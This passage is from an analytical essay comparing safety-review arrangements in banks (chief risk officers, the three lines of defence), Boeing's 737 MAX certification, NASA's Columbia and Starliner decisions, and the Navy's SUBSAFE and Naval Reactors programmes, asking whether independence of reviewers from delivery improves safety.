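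Companies that scored high on the index in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the companies from 2000 to 2008 and found that a higher score was associated with lower risk, even after they adjusted for size, profitability, corporate governance and the link between the chief executive's pay and performance. The 2013 *Journal of Finance* version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the period to 1995–2010. Companies with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next, meaning smaller losses on the worst days for their shares. They also earned a higher return on assets, which is evidence against the idea that strong risk officers merely make banks timid.

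The index measures the risk officer's standing more than whom the officer reports to. A well-paid executive who works for the head of trading could raise a bank's score, while a junior officer who reports directly to the board might add little to it. So the results support giving reviewers status and good pay, but they are weaker evidence about which department reviewers should belong to.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) came closer to that question in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They compared US banks, from a sample of 372, whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. In the crisis of 2007–2008, the banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity, which in those years mostly meant smaller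 losses. Conventional measures of good governance did not help, and some were associated with worse results. However, the study covered only one crisis and measured how banks performed rather than how often risk officers stopped a bad decision. The weaker group also included banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, whereas a merged line of the kind OpenAI adopted runs through an executive below the chief executive.

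Other research is less encouraging. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, followed 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks which appointed a chief risk officer later held more of the new, risky types of derivative. One of their explanations was that the new officers promoted these products as a way to raise returns for a given amount of risk. Another was that traders and their managers policed themselves less once somebody else had the job of watching risk.

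Results for boards are mixed too. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. They do not regard this as failure, because in their theory a committee can be valuable without lowering risk. Many large, complex banks set one up before the Dodd-Frank Act, the US reform law passed after the crisis, made it compulsory for bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets. By contrast, *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators raised their expectations, links better performance to boards that set out how much risk the bank should take, and also finds a strong association with tail risk. The two results may be compatible, because setting up a committee is different from setting a limit on risk.

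### Why the numbers cannot settle it

A cautious bank is likely to hire a powerful risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans, so the officer and the low risk will appear together even if the officer does nothing to reduce risk.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in a crisis, 2% of 100 cautious banks fail and 10% of 100 bold ones do. Suppose also that 80 of the cautious banks but only 20 of the bold ones have an independent risk officer, and that these officers have no effect on whether a bank fails.

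| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risk officer | 80 | 20 | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| No independent risk officer | 20 | 80 | 8.4 | 8.4% |

Banks with an independent officer fail less than half as often as banks without one, purely because of which banks chose to have one. Measuring the officer's independence before the crisis, as Ellul and Yerramilli did, does not remove this selection effect, because the banks were already cautious or risk-taking by then.

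Ellul and Yerramilli knew this, so they compared each bank with itself over time, a method called fixed effects, which removes any difference in caution between banks that stays constant. They also adjusted for the possibility that a bank's past risk influences its later controls. Neither step fully accounts for a change that affects controls and risk at the same time. If a new chief executive who dislikes risk promotes the risk officer and sells the subprime mortgages in the same year, the promotion will seem to have reduced the bank's risk.

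The bias can also run the other way. A bank that has just had a scare, or that plans to enter a dangerous market, has more reason to appoint a strong risk officer, which would make such officers look worse than they are. That could account for part of what Pernell and colleagues found. A law that forces every bank above a certain size to make the same change is a better test, because the change is no longer limited to cautious banks that choose it. But a bank that changes its organization chart only because the law requires it may give the new officer little real influence. Such a test can therefore show the effect of the requirement without showing the effect of a well-supported reviewer.

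### Do three lines dilute responsibility?

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined British banks after the financial crisis and a series of scandals. Its report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), said the three lines model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It argued that the model had blurred responsibility and diluted accountability, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. It also said that much of the work had become box-ticking, with staff following the process instead of exercising judgement.

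The commission had seen this at HBOS, a British bank that used the three lines model and needed a rescue in 2008. In an earlier report, *An Accident Waiting to Happen*, it called the bank's risk function a "cardinal area of weakness". Power lay with the operating divisions rather than the central risk team. Successive group risk directors had little experience in risk and knew their next promotion would have to come from elsewhere in the bank. Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk, told Parliament in 2009 that HBOS had dismissed him after he warned that its sales drive was moving too fast for its controls. HBOS denied this and pointed to a review by the accountants KPMG that had rejected his claims.

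Defenders of the model reply that HBOS adopted the three lines in name only. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) took roughly this view in *The Four Lines of Defence Model for Financial Institutions*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. They attributed past failures to badly designed incentives in the first line, a second line with too little independence and expertise, and auditors who misjudged the risks. They proposed keeping all three lines and adding outside auditors and supervisors as a fourth. The Basel Committee also kept the model in its 2015 principles, alongside the stronger protections for chief risk officers.

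This reply answers the complaint about status well. A risk director whose career depends on the divisions she checks is the kind of reviewer who gives way in the economic models, and the Basel protections address that weakness. The reply is less convincing on responsibility. If traders take less care because a risk department exists, as Pernell and colleagues suspected, a better risk department may make them even less careful, and a fourth line could add to the false comfort.

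British regulators dealt with responsibility separately, through the Senior Managers Regime, which they introduced in March 2016 following the commission's recommendations. Banks must record which senior manager is responsible for each main area of the business. If a breach occurs in that area, regulators can take action against the manager if he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime designates the chief risk officer's role separately from those of the business heads, so a business head cannot shift responsibility for a bad trade by saying that the risk department approved it.

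## Boeing: safety certifiers who reported to the programme

In the United States, a new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. In practice, the FAA lets Boeing employees make most of the safety findings on its behalf, while Boeing manages and pays them. The 737 MAX entered service under this arrangement in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

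### Employees who sign for the regulator

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than fifty years, because manufacturers' engineers know their own designs well and the agency lacks the staff to check everything. It used to appoint individual engineers itself, and each dealt regularly with an FAA official who oversaw the work. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme that delegates the authority to companies and lets experienced ones choose the people who do the work. Boeing had about 1,500 of these people, called "authorized representatives", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

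Boeing has to show that a design meets the regulations. A representative checks the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether it does. The FAA is then supposed to review that work according to risk before it issues the certificate. Boeing pays the representatives, so people with a regulator's authority report to the company whose design they are checking. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions those engineers received. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told The Seattle Times that appointees under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that the new system lacked this check.

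The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff in 2019. Twenty-four were engineers, or one for roughly every 62 representatives, and only six of them were senior. The FAA delegated more of the MAX certification work to Boeing as the programme progressed, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that these had found employees representing Boeing's interests when they should have represented the FAA's. Boeing settled the cases for an initial $12 million and agreed that the holders of the two top jobs in its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit "will not advocate" for the company. The employees who acted for the FAA stayed on Boeing's payroll and under its supervision.

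### A small feature that grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The first version activated only at high speed, in conditions airline flights do not normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

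Indonesian accident investigators later found that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had reason to doubt this as early as November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes a response time of four seconds. Boeing's documents described about that time as typical and the ten-second case as a slow reaction, so the company had identified the danger but treated it as an exception.

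Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so between $200 million and nearly $400 million was at stake. In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to call the software MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They wrote in the minutes that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They put the plan to an authorized representative, who agreed to it.

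In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. It did not repeat its analyses of what would happen if parts of the system failed. A few hours after Boeing's leaders approved the change, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

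The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, says that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" and that nobody had dealt with the possible consequences. The reviewers asked whether poor communication was partly to blame.

### Who knew, and who signed

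Several people each had part of the information that could have stopped the release. The table shows what happened to each part, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| When | Who knew or asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 onwards | At least four authorized representatives came to know of the ten-second test | The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
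| December 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | An adviser to the representatives asked what false sensor data would do | A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once |
| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, but said a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim |
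| 2016 | FAA test pilots learned of the redesign because it affected their flights | They did not tell the other FAA offices |
| August 2017 | A representative learned that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | The representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft |

No rule required the representatives to report most of this. Their job was to determine whether a design complied with the regulations, and a worrying simulator result was not in itself a breach. The faulty warning is the clearest case against them. The approved design included the warning, although it was not essential to safety, so every aircraft Boeing delivered without a working one did not conform to that design.

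The FAA at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser analysis and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected the analysis of the automatic flight controls, which needed corrections, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

Inside Boeing, the redesign had needed approval from Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer and deputy manager. Teal was therefore responsible for both the design and the schedule. He told the committee's staff that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. After the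 MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

Teal therefore had the authority of a combined job without the detailed knowledge that is supposed to justify it.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record in the log that they had used the switches to cut the power. The following day a different crew fought more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

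Boeing and the FAA responded with instructions for pilots but left the aircraft in service. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after regulators in China, Europe and Canada had done so.

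### The survey of undue pressure

In November 2016, at the height of certification, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA unit. More than 520 took part, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had perceived it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and confusion between their roles as FAA representatives and as Boeing experts.

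Only about a third of the representatives answered, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. Even if nobody else had felt any pressure, the 39% of respondents who had would still be about one in seven of the whole unit. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but that is little comfort if nearly a third feared the consequences of doing so.

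AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the joint reviewers also found signs of "undue pressures" on the delegated staff. But neither the survey nor the review compared these employees with certifiers who had a different boss. Some of the reported pressure, such as workload, could exist under any reporting line. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had approved something unsafe as a result.

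### How much the reporting line explains

If the representatives had worked for the FAA, they would probably have told it about the ten-second test, and they would have had no reason to help Boeing avoid scrutiny of a "new function". The reporting line therefore partly explains the FAA's ignorance. It explains the design less well. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a military tanker, with at least two sensors, a single movement per activation and limited force. The engineers who gave the MAX one sensor and repeated movements made a poor technical choice before any representative had to approve it.

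They also relied on assumptions about pilots that were common in the industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures needed updating, especially for emergencies that set off several alarms at once. The rules for modified aircraft let Boeing assess the changed parts of a 1967 design without examining every interaction across the whole aircraft. The reviewers wrote that following every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS and found no breach of the rules. An independent certifier applying those rules might therefore have approved the MAX too.

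The FAA's independence from Boeing also did not ensure that information reached the right people. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but their knowledge never reached the officials deciding on pilot training. The joint reviewers found that "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" worked on the MAX and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff answered.

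Competition made these problems worse, because Airbus had launched the more efficient A320neo and Boeing wanted to respond quickly and cheaply. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2013 they rejected an engineer's request for an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. An executive with no role in certification would have felt the same pressure from customers and shareholders.

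Maintenance and piloting also contributed to the crashes. The Indonesian investigators listed the badly calibrated sensor and the incomplete log entry among the causes of the Lion Air crash. American investigators later argued that the final Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's handling of the aircraft. These failings help explain the two crashes, but Boeing had certified the MAX on the assumption that ordinary crews would cope with a faulty sensor.

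The committee's staff put heavy blame on delegation and conflicts of interest. The joint reviewers took no position on whether delegation is desirable, but asked whether a less bureaucratic version would let people talk more freely. The sequence of events better fits the reviewers' emphasis on communication. Boeing's representatives asked some of the right questions, but the arrangement kept those questions inside the company, where colleagues could dismiss them.

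### New reporting lines and a new law

Until the autumn of 2019, most Boeing engineers reported to the leaders of individual businesses and programmes. Boeing then had its engineers report to the company's chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Disagreements between engineering and delivery could therefore reach the top of the company before a programme manager had settled them. Boeing also created a Product and Services Safety organisation to investigate safety concerns and complaints of undue pressure. Its head reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board, so employees could appeal to someone outside their programme.

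The new organisation's first head was Beth Pasztor, who had led the ODA unit as vice president for safety at Boeing's commercial aircraft division. That experience gave her a detailed knowledge of delegation, but it also meant the new organisation did not start with an outsider's view of the old one.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to certify aircraft on its behalf, though they remain on the manufacturer's payroll. To address pressure on these employees, it protects their direct contact with FAA staff and allows civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. It also addresses the technical error behind MCAS by requiring the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on critical design features.

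The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere or retaliate, but that managers could still punish representatives through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. It also described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

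### The door plug and the return of delegated powers

On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts, and no one had recorded the removal. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA's oversight.

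The accident is weak evidence about whether moving the engineers was a good idea, because the fault lay in assembly and record-keeping rather than design. It does show that an independent final signature has limits. Since late 2019 the FAA, not Boeing, had issued the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. But its inspectors had no record that anyone had opened the plug, and they could not see that the bolts were missing.

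More than five years earlier, in June 2018, a manager at the same factory, Ed Pierson, told the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure and exhausted workers were endangering quality, and later urged him to halt production. Pierson told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to every member of the board. A company lawyer spoke to him, but the board never answered. The committee found no evidence that production faults caused either MAX crash, but Pierson's experience shows that a reviewer can take a concern to the board and still get no decision.

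After the door-plug accident the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month and increased its inspections, but in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that to meet the company's delivery schedule, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a MAX that the member had decided did not comply. If the allegation is right, a certifier still faced pressure from outside the unit years after the reorganisation and the new law.

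Later the same month, the FAA began to return one of the powers it had taken from Boeing. It allowed the company to issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch the aircraft being built. In October it raised the production cap to 42 a month.

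## The Space Shuttle and the Navy: separated and combined authority compared

No outside regulator had to approve Space Shuttle flights, so NASA certified each launch itself. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken the heat shield on the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's structure and culture were as much to blame for the accident as the foam. To explain why, it compared the Shuttle programme with two US Navy safety programmes and with a company that checks rockets for the Air Force.

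### Who paid for safety at NASA

NASA had a safety office separate from the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for most of the detailed safety work. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended creating the office, with a head who would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA opened it that July, and by 2003 it was signing the certificate of flight readiness before each launch. But its head only set policy and gave advice, while safety staff at NASA's field centres did the detailed work.

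A programme with more money could "buy" more safety support from a centre. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that this left the centres' safety staff without enough independence. NASA kept the arrangement. The board objected that programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". NASA therefore combined programme and safety authority through the budget, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

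One job at the Johnson Space Center in Houston combined four safety roles. The official who held it represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the process. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, so he had to give an independent opinion of his own work.

The programme also controlled waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a technical requirement. NASA tracked 5,396 hazards on the Shuttle and classed 4,222 of them as failures that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, or about three-quarters. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA gave a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part, so the large number of waivers does not prove carelessness. But the managers who decided whether a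 redesign was possible also had to find the money and time for it.

### The request for pictures

Launch video showed the foam hitting Columbia, and NASA formed a Debris Assessment Team of engineers to work out whether it had done serious damage. The team asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers in the Shuttle programme refused because they had already decided that the foam strike was a maintenance problem to deal with after landing. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without pictures that could have shown the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this an inverted burden of proof, because an organisation should ask its staff to show that a dangerous operation is safe.

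The team had no pictures, so it relied partly on Crater, a computer model for estimating damage from debris. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could properly handle. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and the Houston engineers were running the analysis for the first time without their more experienced colleagues. Nobody asked those colleagues for help, and no safety specialist stepped in.

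The warning then lost detail as it passed up to management. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after they had cut it to fit the schedule, and the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, heard a three-minute version. One slide mentioned the difference in size only at the bottom, under a title suggesting that the analysis was conservative. Worried e-mails between engineers at two NASA centres never reached the team. Safety staff were present at every level of these discussions but said very little.

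Managers had reason to doubt their own position. Foam had struck a booster rocket two flights before Columbia's, and a readiness review had allowed the next shuttle to fly anyway. During Columbia's flight, the head of the Mission Management Team looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. NASA was also under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station on time, and a serious finding about foam could have delayed the launch.

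Still, combined authority doesn't fully explain the accident. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and independent safety staff might have grown used to it too. NASA had cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to a news report by Graham Warwick, so experienced people would have been scarce under either arrangement. Managers also assumed, without studying the question, that nobody could save a damaged shuttle in orbit, so pictures of the damage seemed pointless.

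There is stronger evidence that control over funding mattered. After the accident, the board had foam fired at the wing's protective panels to see how much they could take. It argued that in a strong safety culture, NASA's own experts would have had the authority to run such a test. That would have been difficult while the Shuttle programme decided which safety work to fund.

### An independent technical authority

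The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving control of technical requirements from the Shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. The authority would write the standards the Shuttle had to meet, and only it could waive them. It would also analyse hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of the Shuttle's safety staff.

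"The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said at the time, in Warwick's account.

A technical authority has more power than the second line in the three lines model, because it makes the decision itself. If a part fails to meet the standard, the programme manager can repair it, redesign it or ask for a waiver, but cannot grant the waiver.

In 2002 a task force had suggested a simpler reform, in which launching a shuttle would need three "keys" held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety organisation. Any of the three could stop the launch. The board considered this imperfect but agreed that somebody independent needed that power. The holder of a final key can act only on the information they have on launch day, a limitation that the 737 MAX door-plug accident showed. The owner of a requirement sees each exception when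 it is first requested, which may be years before the launch.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy had divided authority in this way since the 1960s. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during diving tests with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed and let in seawater. Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and make sure a flooded one can surface. The Navy limited how deep existing submarines could dive until each passed an independent recertification.

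SUBSAFE splits authority three ways. A programme manager builds or maintains the submarine and answers for its cost and schedule. A technical authority owns the safety requirements. Safety and quality staff check that the work meets them. The programme manager cannot relax a critical requirement without approval from the other two, but may choose among designs that the technical authority accepts.

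Auditors examine each submarine before the Navy certifies it, and they separately audit the shipyards and offices that do the work. They look for physical records of materials, welds and tests, and do not accept an engineer's assurance that a weld is sound in place of a missing record. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that SUBSAFE grants few waivers and is relatively immune to budget pressure, and that the Navy trains staff extensively on its past accidents. NASA had clear requirements too, but it waived them more easily and had not used its own accidents to train new engineers and managers.

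The Navy says it lost about one submarine every three years to accidents between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people on board. Scorpion had not completed the SUBSAFE work or been certified, so no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk.

That is an impressive record, though the loss of Scorpion adds less to it than it first seems to. Investigators never established why the submarine sank. One theory blames a torpedo, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons, so certification might not have saved it. Submarines also improved in many other ways after 1963, as the Navy changed its designs, training and organisation. The record shows that divided authority is compatible with very few losses over several decades, but we can't tell from it how many losses that division prevented.

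The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch and has no stake in their cost or schedule. The board credited this checking with reducing the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Those figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the board did not adjust them for differences between the rockets. A new commercial design would probably fail more often than a mature military one, whoever checked it.

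### Naval Reactors

The best case for merging sign-off and delivery also comes from the Navy. Naval Reactors is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy. Its director is responsible for the research, design, construction, testing, maintenance and disposal of the nuclear power plants on American warships, and for crew training, as well as for safety. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If every reactor-year carried the same risk, that record would make a true rate above one accident in about 1,800 reactor-years unlikely.

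The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired Naval Reactors for making safety part of every engineer's job rather than merely assigning it to an independent oversight group. An engineer who designs a valve there can't assume that a reviewer in another building will catch a mistake. This avoids the laxity that Pernell and colleagues suspected among bank traders.

The director also has unusual job protection. President Reagan fixed the term at eight years by executive order in 1982, and ending it early requires both the Navy secretary and the energy secretary to agree. A submarine takes years to build, so a director will often still be in office when a reactor approved early in the term goes to sea. A long term would therefore make the director personally feel more of any harm. It also makes it harder for an impatient superior to replace a director who says no.

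Technical knowledge is spread throughout Naval Reactors. Senior headquarters staff rotate through field jobs, and the office records why it adopted each technical requirement so that nobody later drops one without knowing its purpose. The office also keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories. They report directly to headquarters, not through local managers, so the director does not depend on a shipyard's account of its own work.

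The Navy also has formal ways to raise disagreement. Contractors send written recommendations that independent colleagues have reviewed, and leaders ask for minority opinions. If nobody offers one, management must examine the proposal critically itself. During Columbia's flight, by contrast, Shuttle managers treated silence as agreement.

Naval Reactors has no customers waiting for a product and no rival about to release a better one. It does not earn more by approving a reactor sooner, and nobody in the office holds shares that rise when a submarine is delivered. The Navy does want its ships on time, and during the Cold War it wanted them urgently.

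### What did the work?

The board listed Naval Reactors, along with SUBSAFE, as an example of separation rather than a merged line, because in safety matters both keep technical authority and funding apart from programme management. This is consistent with calling Naval Reactors merged, because its director combines delivery and safety only for the reactor. Other officials manage the construction of the whole submarine, and the fleet operates it, within limits that Naval Reactors sets. The director can refuse to accept a reactor risk even if refusing delays the submarine.

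| | Space Shuttle, 2003 | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the vehicle's cost and schedule | Shuttle programme | Submarine programme manager | Submarine programme manager |
| Who can waive a safety requirement | Shuttle programme | Technical authority, with the safety and quality staff | Naval Reactors, for the reactor |
| Is engineering combined with safety? | Yes, within the programme | Partly, in the technical authority | Yes, under one director |
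| Can the programme cut the safety budget? | Yes | Largely not | No |
| Record | Two shuttles lost by 2003 | No certified submarine lost | No reactor accident |

The Shuttle programme and Naval Reactors both put engineering and safety under one authority, but their safety records were very different. SUBSAFE, which split authority three ways, also did well. Combining the jobs therefore does not by itself explain the Shuttle's failures or Naval Reactors' success. The two Navy programmes share three features that the Shuttle programme lacked: a barrier between safety requirements and the manager of the vehicle's schedule, protected funding, and few waivers.

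Protection from schedule pressure and budget cuts was probably the most important condition at Naval Reactors, because particular failures at NASA, such as the foam test that nobody ran, can be traced to its absence. The technical staff must have mattered too, since a director who did not understand reactors could have used the same authority badly. The importance of the director's long term is harder to judge. It may keep a good director in place, but SUBSAFE managed without an equivalent, and Admiral Hyman Rickover had already run the nuclear programme for more than thirty years when the executive order set the term's length. The reactors' clean record continued after Rickover left in 1982, which suggests it did not depend on one exceptional person.

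Three programmes are too few to separate causes that occur together. The board also chose its Navy examples because they had good records, so it would not have included a programme with divided authority and a bad record. It learned about the Navy largely from the Navy itself. The Naval Reactors Historical Association names five people from the nuclear propulsion programme who served on the board's analysis and support team, and admirals had good reason to present their methods favourably.

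Avoiding reactor accidents is also a narrower achievement than avoiding deaths. When the nuclear-powered submarines Thresher and Scorpion sank, 228 people died. An executive responsible for both the delivery and the safety of one part of a system can keep that part safe even when the whole system is lost.

### NASA's technical authority and Starliner

NASA adopted the idea of a technical authority after Columbia and later divided it among specialists in engineering, safety and health. The programmes they check do not fund them, and if a programme manager overrules them, they can appeal as far as the administrator. Congress asked the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that advises NASA, to report every year on whether the agency was following the accident board's recommendations.

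The arrangement had a hard test in June 2024, when two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built for NASA. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. The crew docked after four of them recovered. NASA spent months deciding whether the astronauts could safely come home in Starliner, then sent it back empty. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025.

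NASA released an investigation of the flight in February 2026, based partly on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes it at length. Some interviewees felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof 21 years earlier. Others thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme were lobbying for Starliner, which discouraged dissent. One compared arguing the opposite side to "pushing a rock uphill".

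NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, which gave the programme a reason to want Starliner to succeed. The investigators listed the aim of having two companies among the root causes because it had led the programme to accept more risk. The other root causes were NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme, which left it short of data about the capsule, and Boeing's weak systems engineering. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling whether the thrusters could stand the heat.

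Managers had described the debate more calmly in 2024. That year, The Space Review reported that Steve Stich, who ran the commercial crew programme, said he would not call it heated and that the decision to return the capsule empty had been unanimous. Officials also said that nobody had filed a formal dissent because NASA had not yet reached a decision to dissent from. A right of appeal that begins only after a decision gives engineers little help during the weeks when their managers are still deciding.

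It was also unclear whose decision it was. Had NASA declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked, its safety office would have been responsible for the investigation. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the advisory panel, who said that without a declaration "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for far too long. The panel has since recommended that NASA require such declarations promptly. It had become more critical since its previous annual report, which commended NASA's handling of the flight, according to Tribou in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

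Starliner does not show that technical authority failed outright, because the people who doubted the capsule kept arguing and NASA made the cautious choice to return it empty despite the pressure. Another thruster failed during the return, leaving one backup whose loss would have killed any crew aboard. But the doubts did not prevent the launch, and afterwards the arguments went on for months under managers who, many witnesses believed, could succeed only if Starliner flew.

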